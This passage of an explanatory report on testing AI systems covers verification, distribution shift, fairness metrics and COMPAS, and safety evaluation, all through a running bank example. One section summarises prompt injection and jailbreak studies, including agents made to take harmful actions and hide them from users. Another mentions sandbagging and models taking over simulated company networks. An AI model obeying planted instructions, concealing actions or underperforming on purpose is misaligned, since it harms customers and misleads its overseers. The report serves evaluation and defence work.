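Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Some programs replace the separate ranges with a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre point plus a set of directions in which the values can move. The zonotope preserves some of the relationships between units. Other programs bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs.

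The 2026 competition had 13 entries and 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks in its main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the previous year's main track. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that tries a gradient attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551.

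Participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often verification works on real systems. The programs also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

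Network size is only part of the difficulty, as the range of problems shows:

| Competition benchmark | Approximate number of weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

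The largest network had just 18 problems, and some of them allowed a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers, which are closest in design to a language model, had two or three layers and were right on only about 60% of unaltered pictures.

Proving properties of a small neural network that screens loan applications from 20 form fields could therefore be feasible. The bank might even prove that a higher income never lowers the score. Without a proof, it could check this metamorphic relation only on individual pairs of applications. Some of the competition's problems require proofs of this kind.

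Robustness is harder to prove for the bank's assistant. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts just ten fragments long. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of single attention layers in GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model from 2019, but those certificates don't cover a whole reply. The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that first turns each sentence into numbers for it.

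### New populations and settings

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Benchmarks reproduce such shifts mainly by altering existing data or by using differences that occurred naturally. CIFAR-10-C adds fog, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 images, while WILDS includes wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and tissue samples from another hospital.

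Accuracy on familiar data is often a good guide to which model will do best on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some CIFAR-10-C corruptions and for tissue samples. Even where it is strong, accuracy can fall on new data. If every screener lost 20 percentage points of accuracy in a new region, the most accurate one in the original region could still be the most accurate there, but the bank might not want to use any of them.

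Predicting how much accuracy will fall is harder, especially when the bank will not know for years who repays. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy on new cases without knowing their outcomes. It found that when networks' accuracy on new data plotted against their accuracy on old data forms a straight line (after a transformation of the scores), the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on nearly the same line. Suppose pairs of screeners that agree on 90% of old applications agree on about 80% of those from the new region. The bank would then expect a screener with 90% accuracy on old applications to have about 80% on the new ones. If the agreement rates do not form a clear line, accuracy probably doesn't either, and the bank should not trust the estimate.

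Misleading features can break these patterns. In an experiment in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the right label depended on an object's shape, but colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour and scored close to 99% on the training data but 14% on the test data. A model that used only shape scored about 85% on both. A screener might likewise learn to favour applications from a branch with an unusually careful loan officer, and continue to do so after the officer left.

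*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy after a shift in the data and shows that they failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong misleading correlations. Old loan records may well have both problems.

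A direct test is safer. The bank could train the screener without one region or the most recent year, then test it on the data left out. The same test can check a vendor's claim that its training method copes with shifts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods with ordinary training on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully done, performed as well as the best of them. The bank would still need to watch for drift once the screener is in use.

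### Typos, rewording and irrelevant text

For a language model, S(x) contains different ways of asking for the same thing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy falls when the questions in well-known benchmarks are altered. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

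| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Rewording the questions lowered most models' scores only slightly, but another language model did the rewording and may have made the questions easier to read. Customers' own wording could be harder. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so a bank that chooses an assistant by its score on cleanly written questions may not get the best one for its customers.

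Romanou and colleagues also separate difficulty from brittleness. They split the variance of the results as for repeated runs, but use different versions of a question instead of runs. Suppose the bank asks each of its 400 questions in ten ways. The assistant always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the other 20% right in five of the ten versions. Its average accuracy is 80%, but its robust accuracy over the ten versions is 70%. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and differences between versions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of it. In the study, these differences accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. That share is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version once and could not separate this effect from the model's ordinary randomness.

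More reasoning does not necessarily make a model more robust to typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text in which 10% of words had one character replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 9.3 points, and by 14.7 points with its reasoning mode switched on. Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on smaller models. The paper attributes the difference between typos and filler words to the way models divide text into fragments, since a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces. Spell-checking did not reliably restore accuracy.

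Some of those losses may not reflect a lack of robustness. Most of the failures on mathematics problems came from damaged numbers, which a person could not always recover either. If the bank tests its assistant with typos, it should leave out any that change the amount of a transfer. The bank also cannot assume that a larger model will be more robust, since *LANTERN* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size.

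Irrelevant text does more damage when it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting material to 11 sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score (a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst results) fell by 9% with random documents, 20% with unrelated chat histories and 38% with misleading text written to look relevant. Tools improved performance on clean tasks but worsened it on noisy ones, apparently because agents relied too heavily on the tools' output. Plainly irrelevant material affects some models more than others. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several open models solved every logic problem despite 128 unnecessary rules, while another's accuracy fell to 65% with 64.

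### Hostile instructions

Someone could also write the irrelevant text on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, a fraudster might send the bank a letter with instructions for the assistant to change a customer's address. In a jailbreak, the user writes prompts meant to bypass the model's safeguards.

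*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all of the 41 scenarios, hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

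These rates do not estimate how often attacks would succeed at the bank. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more than a fraudster would usually know. They also had only one turn to succeed, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

The setting and the number of attempts can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's own account of its tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% after 24 attempts. Some situations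 evidently resist repeated attacks much better than others, so the bank cannot calculate the risk from many attempts using the success rate of a single attempt.

Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

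A low attack success rate is much weaker evidence of robustness if the testers used a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that relied on the wording of the model's instructions, the rate was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adapted ones. The tests differed, so the percentages cannot be compared between defences, but they show that the original evaluations were too weak.

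The same difference appears in recent commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted most attacks, including almost all fixed ones, and that most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's replies.

Testers can also measure how much work an attack takes. When the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, the UK government said the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, Computer Weekly reported. Several hours of work may deter a casual fraudster, but not an organised group that can reuse the jailbreak on thousands of accounts.

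The bank should therefore ask a vendor what the testers knew about the safeguards, how many attempts they made in each scenario and whether they changed their attacks when an attempt failed. The answers also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, because a fixed set of attacks soon stops being a serious test.

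## Measuring fairness

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the bank for a loan. In group A 600 of them would repay, and in group B 400 would. In both groups the screener approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 120 |
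| Would default, refused | 320 | 480 |

Some common definitions of fairness class this screener as fair and others class it as unfair.

### Definitions

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, divides definitions of fairness into group fairness, which compares rates between groups, and individual fairness, which compares similar people.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means equal approval rates:

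Pr[approve | A] = Pr[approve | B]

The screener approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, so it misses parity by 12 percentage points, more than the bank's limit of 10. The bank can calculate this gap from its decisions alone, without knowing who would have repaid.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

Pr[approve | would repay, A] = Pr[approve | would repay, B]

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

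Pr[approve | would default, A] = Pr[approve | would default, B]

The screener satisfies both exactly, with rates of 80% and 20% in each group.

Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. People with the same score should be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to:

Pr[repay | score s, A] = Pr[repay | score s, B], for every s

A stricter version also requires this probability to equal s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.70 repay. Predictive parity requires the groups to have the same repayment rate among everyone the bank approves. The screener fails this test because 480 of 560 approved applicants in group A would repay (86%), compared with 320 of 440 in group B (73%). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, since one group's scores may cluster just above the cutoff while the other's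 are spread higher.

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results:

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different two applicants are, and D measures how different their chances of approval are. Choosing d is difficult. Someone at the bank has to decide, for example, whether a two-year break from work to raise a child makes an applicant different in a way that matters for a loan.

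Two related definitions avoid a general measure of similarity. Causal fairness requires the decision to stay the same when the tester changes only the applicant's sex or another sensitive attribute. The bank's matched pairs are based on this definition. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same when the tester also changes whatever the attribute would have caused, which might include the career break. Testing this requires a causal model of applicants' lives, which the bank doesn't have. Deleting the applicant's sex from the form doesn't reliably prevent the screener from using it, because the screener can often infer it from occupation or work history.

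### Why the definitions conflict

The bank could reach demographic parity by approving another 120 people from group B. If it can't tell which of the refused applicants would repay, only about 17 of the 120 would do so. The screener would then approve 37% of the people in group B who would default, compared with 20% in group A, so equalised odds would no longer hold. Of all approved applicants in group B, 60% would repay.

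Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found something similar in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. They trained neural networks on Adult, a standard dataset, to predict who earns more than $50,000. An ordinary network's rate of positive predictions differed by 17.2 percentage points between men and women, and its equal-opportunity gap was 7.5 points. Training for demographic parity cut the difference in positive predictions to 0.4 points, but the equal-opportunity gap rose to 32.3 points.

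Chouldechova explains the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds with an identity. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, PPV the share of approved applicants who would repay, TPR the approval rate among people who would repay and FPR the approval rate among people who would default. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this gives an FPR of 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 20%. For the same PPV and TPR in group B, where p/(1 − p) is 0.67, the FPR would have to be 8.9%. So when repayment rates differ, a screener with equal PPVs cannot also have equal error rates. The only meaningful exception is a screener that never approves anyone who would default, since (1 − PPV) is then zero in both groups.

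Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: calibration in the strict sense, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for those who would not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the score predicts perfectly.

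A short calculation shows why. Call the average score y among people who would repay and x among people who would default. Strict calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its repayment rate, so:

- Group A: 0.6 = 0.6y + 0.4x
- Group B: 0.4 = 0.4y + 0.6x

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Any two different repayment rates give the same answer. If the rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including the useless one in which everybody gets the same score.

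The result applies to any method of scoring, including a panel of experienced loan officers. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal repayment rates or nearly perfect prediction. The conflict is therefore mild when the groups' repayment rates are similar. If 58% of group B would repay instead of 40%, the original screener's approval gap and difference in PPV would each be about 1 point, and the bank could reasonably ignore both.

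### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

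| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica judged COMPAS by the error rates in the second and third rows, which are clearly worse for Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied by citing predictive parity, shown in the last row, where the groups differ by only 4 points. Other researchers defended the tool as calibrated. Chouldechova checked both defences on ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS is approximately calibrated and satisfies predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or higher. Vadlamani and colleagues report that the auditing tool AVOIR also supported each side's claim when given that side's criterion.

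The different reoffending rates would have produced a disparity even if COMPAS had correctly flagged white reoffenders as often as Black ones and a higher-risk rating had been right 63% of the time for both groups. Under the identity, the false positive rate would still have been about 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Northpointe could have narrowed that gap by using different cutoffs for each group, but a higher-risk rating would then have meant something different for Black and white defendants.

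Chouldechova also shows that if a court adds a fixed penalty for everyone rated higher risk, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. This difference can arise even when the ratings satisfy predictive parity. With a penalty of 12 extra months, ProPublica's figures give a difference of 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months.

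According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made an error in building its two-year dataset that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values of 63% and 59% are therefore probably too high. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rate is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only among reoffenders, so both hardly change.

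The two sides largely agreed about the numbers, and more data could not have settled their disagreement about which errors mattered. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge wants a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant.

### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

The screener's approval rate is 0.44 for group B and 0.56 for group A, a ratio of 0.79. This is just below the minimum of 0.80 under the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out for employee selection. Eight more approvals in group B would have raised the ratio to the minimum.

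The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines on employee selection, which include the rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the EEOC's summary, other agencies could continue to interpret the guidelines as before.

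Lending law changed on July 21, 2026, when a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule took effect. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact, meaning liability for unequal results without proof of intent, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A former bureau official, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, called the rule unlawful and thought the courts might reject it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still counts under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. Under these federal rules, the bank's 12-point gap could therefore create a legal risk for its mortgages but not for its car loans. Some local laws also require bias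 audits of automated systems.

### Sampling error and small groups

The bank will usually have fewer than 1,000 applicants from each group. With 500, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point gap is:

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/500 + 0.44 × 0.56/500) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points

The true gap could be from about 6 to 18 points. The interval for the ratio is about 0.69 to 0.89, so the bank could not tell whether the screener would pass the four-fifths rule on future applicants. Equal opportunity is harder to measure because only the people who would repay count towards it, 300 in group A and 200 in group B. The two groups' sample rates are identical, but the margin of error on the gap between them is about 7 points.

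If group B had 50 applicants and group A had 500, the margin of error on the approval gap would be about 14 percentage points. A bank with few applicants from a group could easily report "no significant difference" while treating that group much worse. The bank should report the confidence interval, and could combine several years of applications if the screener and the applicants have not changed much.

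Checking sex and age separately can miss differences between groups defined by both. Suppose equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women apply, and the screener approves 40%, 60%, 60% and 40% of them, respectively. Men and women both have an approval rate of 50%, as do younger and older people, so the separate checks show no difference. But the approval rate for older women is 20 percentage points lower than for older men.

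Checking every combination soon leaves too little data on each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per combination. Forty independent tests at the 5% level would also have an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The bank could test a few combinations it has reason to worry about, then check any gap it finds on new applications.

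### Missing groups and biased outcomes

An evaluator can't compare groups without data on who belongs to them. That data may become scarcer in US employment because the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workforce.

Lenders that don't record ethnicity sometimes estimate it from names and addresses, but wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, their true approval rates are 56% and 44%, and the bank guesses correctly for 80% of each. The approval rate would be 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6% for people labeled A and 46.4% for people labeled B. The measured gap would be 7.2 points, so the screener would meet the bank's limit of 10 even though its true gap is 12.

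If the bank knows how accurate its guesses are, it can divide 7.2 by (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) and recover the 12 points, much as it corrected for a model judge's errors. This works only if the wrong guesses are unrelated to approval. People from group B who live in richer neighbourhoods may be more likely both to get a loan and to be mislabelled as A, which would make the corrected figure wrong too.

Errors in the recorded outcome are harder to detect. ProPublica counted arrests because nobody has a record of all crimes. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, some white defendants recorded as not reoffending did reoffend but weren't caught, which would distort every rate in the table.

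Loan records can have the same problem. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group B would repay if the bank gave them the short extensions it routinely gives group A. The bank refused extensions to 100 of those 500 and recorded them as defaulters. A screener that matched the records perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration on those records, but it would refuse 20% of the creditworthy people in group B. Demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, so checking it could at least reveal the difference in approval rates. To find the cause, the bank would have to examine how its staff handled late payments.

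### Testing one query at a time

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or face a limit on how many the bank allows. Pitsiorlas and colleagues propose a sequential test, which lets the auditor stop once the evidence is strong enough. If g is the true gap and δ the largest gap allowed, the hypotheses are:

- Compliance: g ≤ δ
- Violation: g > δ

Suppose the screener has approved s of the n applicants queried so far from one group. If that group's true approval rate is p, the likelihood of the result is:

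p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

Multiplying the likelihoods for the two groups gives L, the likelihood of a pair of approval rates.

After each query, the auditor finds the pair of rates that best explains the results with a gap above δ and the pair that best explains them with a gap of at most δ, then compares the two:

Λ = ln(highest L with g > δ / highest L with g ≤ δ)

The auditor reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. If neither happens before the auditor reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of cases, the result is "inconclusive". The two bounds come from a classical test with a 5% chance of failing a compliant system and a 20% chance of missing a violation. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim those error rates for their own test, because each hypothesis covers many possible gaps and the auditor draws from a limited pool of cases. Tests based on betting can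 give firmer guarantees for continuous monitoring.

If the limit were 5 points, the compliant rates that best fit the results for the bank's 500 applicants per group would be 52.5% and 47.5%, and Λ would be 2.46. If approvals continued at the observed rates, the auditor could report a violation after about 62 more applicants from each group. With the bank's actual limit of 10 points, rates of 55% and 45% fit the results almost as well as 56% and 44%, so Λ is only 0.2. The auditor would then need about 13,700 applicants in total to report a violation, far more than the maximum. Λ grows roughly with the square of the distance between the observed gap and the limit, which is why the auditor can need so many applicants to reach a decision when the gap is near the limit.

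Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran the test 20 times on each of several networks that predict income, with a limit of 5 points on the gap between men and women. They used Adult and a newer dataset from the American Community Survey (ACS). These are the results for one type of network when the auditor sees only its decisions:

| Data and criterion | True gap (points) | Average queries | Inconclusive runs |
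|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 0% |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 25% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 80% |

Testing for equal opportunity needs more cases because the auditor can use only those with a positive outcome. Of the bank's 2,000 applicants, the auditor could use only the 1,000 who would repay, and would first have to know who they were. The experiment probably overstates this effect because, on the Adult dataset, the equal-opportunity gap was also much closer to the limit than the parity gap, and a gap close to the limit slows the test under either criterion.

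More access sometimes helped. When the auditor could see the raw numbers that the network turns into probabilities, the parity test on ACS took an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349. But the auditor was then testing for a gap in those numbers, which is only a proxy for a gap in decisions, and the same access made the equal-opportunity test on ACS less conclusive.

Using every available query looked more accurate, with the right verdict in 95% to 100% of runs, but part of that advantage was guaranteed by the setup. For equal opportunity on the Adult dataset, the full test used all 3,362 positive cases. The true gap was calculated from the same cases, so the test could not have been wrong. An auditor with a fixed number of queries might sensibly start with the sequential test and save the remaining queries for systems it leaves undecided.

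### Changing the name in a text

The bank's assistant rarely approves or refuses anything, so it leaves few decisions to compare between groups. Testers can instead give it the same text twice, changing only the name. Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 letters disputing a fee and recommends whether to refund it. Each letter appears once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. The assistant recommends a refund for both versions of 700 letters, neither version of 240, only the A version of 40 and only the B version of 20.

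The difference is 2 points in favour of group A, with a margin of error of only about 1.5 points because the letters are otherwise identical. The evidence of bias is that, of the 60 letters where the assistant's answer differed between versions, 40 favoured group A and 20 favoured the other group. The 60 differences alone wouldn't be evidence of bias, since a language model may change its answer when it reads the same letter twice. Testers should also use many names, because one name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as ethnicity.

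Recent studies have mostly applied the method to job applications, and their results differ on which groups the models favor. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Testing for sex alone or race alone would have missed part of this pattern.

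The setting of a fairness test can change its result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that instructions not to discriminate seemed to remove bias in simple hiring tests, but stopped working when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

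This and the poor agreement that Desai and colleagues found between bias benchmarks are reasons to doubt that a simple name test predicts how a model will treat people in use. Neither résumé study followed real applicants to see who got a job. For the bank, a clean result on short invented letters would be weak evidence of how its assistant will treat customers. A better test would use real letters, keep the assistant's full instructions and tools, and change only the names. Even that test could miss unequal treatment linked to customers' dialect, address or the kinds of problem they write about, because it holds these constant.

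### Injustice outside the model

All of these measures start from the point at which someone applies. If employers underpay people in group B, or other lenders charge them more, fewer of them will be able to repay. A bank that adopts equalised odds accepts the resulting 40% repayment rate as a fact about its applicants. Approval figures also leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and do not show what happened to those who were refused and borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and warns that a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still do harm, depending on how people use it.

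The objection is a good reason not to call a system fair just because it passed a test, but a weaker reason to stop measuring. ProPublica could not have found the disparity in COMPAS by reading individual files, and some measures can extend beyond the model, as Chouldechova's calculation of extra penalties does. Measurement can also show the harm a remedy might do. Equalising the bank's approval rates meant lending to another 120 people in group B, about 103 of whom would have defaulted, and a default harms the borrower as well as the bank. Smaller loans or lower interest rates might help group B more than a lower cutoff, but the bank would have to look beyond the screener to find out.

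## Measuring safety

The bank can measure fairness from its screener's daily decisions, but it has no similar record of the harm it fears most from its assistant, because nobody has yet used the assistant to empty customers' accounts. To judge that risk, the bank has to find out both what the assistant can do and what it tends to do.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes between a model's capabilities, or what it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities, or what it tends to do. For example, a model may know how to help someone develop a biological weapon and still refuse. A capability evaluation gets the system to do its best, while a propensity evaluation gives it a choice and records what it does. If a bank's assistant could not move money at all, the bank would not need to test whether it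 would. Safety assessments have historically relied on limits of this kind, which become rarer as models improve.

### What an average hides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average but never take over the network. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

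Averages are also a poor measure of propensities. An assistant that behaves well in 99.99% of 2 million conversations a year behaves badly in 200, and the bank needs to know whether it was rude to those customers or stole their savings. The average also depends on which scenarios are tested. A tester can halve the measured rate of bad behaviour by adding an equal number of scenarios in which the assistant has no incentive to misbehave.

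### From a threat to a decision

A capability evaluation is useful only if its result can change what someone does. For the bank, the steps might be:

1. Threat model (who could cause which harm, and how): a fraudster with a stolen staff login uses the assistant to drain many accounts before anyone notices.
2. Task: in a copy of the bank's systems, the assistant has to move money out of 50 dummy accounts without setting off the fraud alarm.
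3. Elicitation: engineers switch off the assistant's refusals, improve its instructions and tools, and give it plenty of time.
4. Threshold: the bank treats the assistant as capable if it succeeds in any of 20 runs.
5. Decision: if it does, the bank limits how much money one login can move in a day.

The bank should settle the last two steps before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome one. Twenty failures would not be conclusive either, because the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

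Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. Much of it involves building a scaffold, software that gives a language model tools, memory and a way of planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which a simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, a scaffold helped o1-preview beat the median human with 59.1% of its solutions to machine-learning contests, up from 13.6%. Evaluators should also state the budget of tokens, or word fragments. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated in February 2026 that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months.

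A low score is only a lower bound on ability, because a better scaffold might raise it and some models can underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. No laboratory test covers that range of systems. After preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out a level does so without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

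The choice of tasks can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on attacks against real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A threshold at 25% of hard tasks would separate the two models, but one at the elite level would not. Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, one slightly and the other clearly, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

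A developer may decide to release the model with safeguards, which then need their own tests. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

### A simulated company network

AISI's next network, Zero Energy, was much harder. The institute had left weak points for a model to find in its first simulation, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no intentionally planted way in, whose design had been through a security review. It took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

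| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

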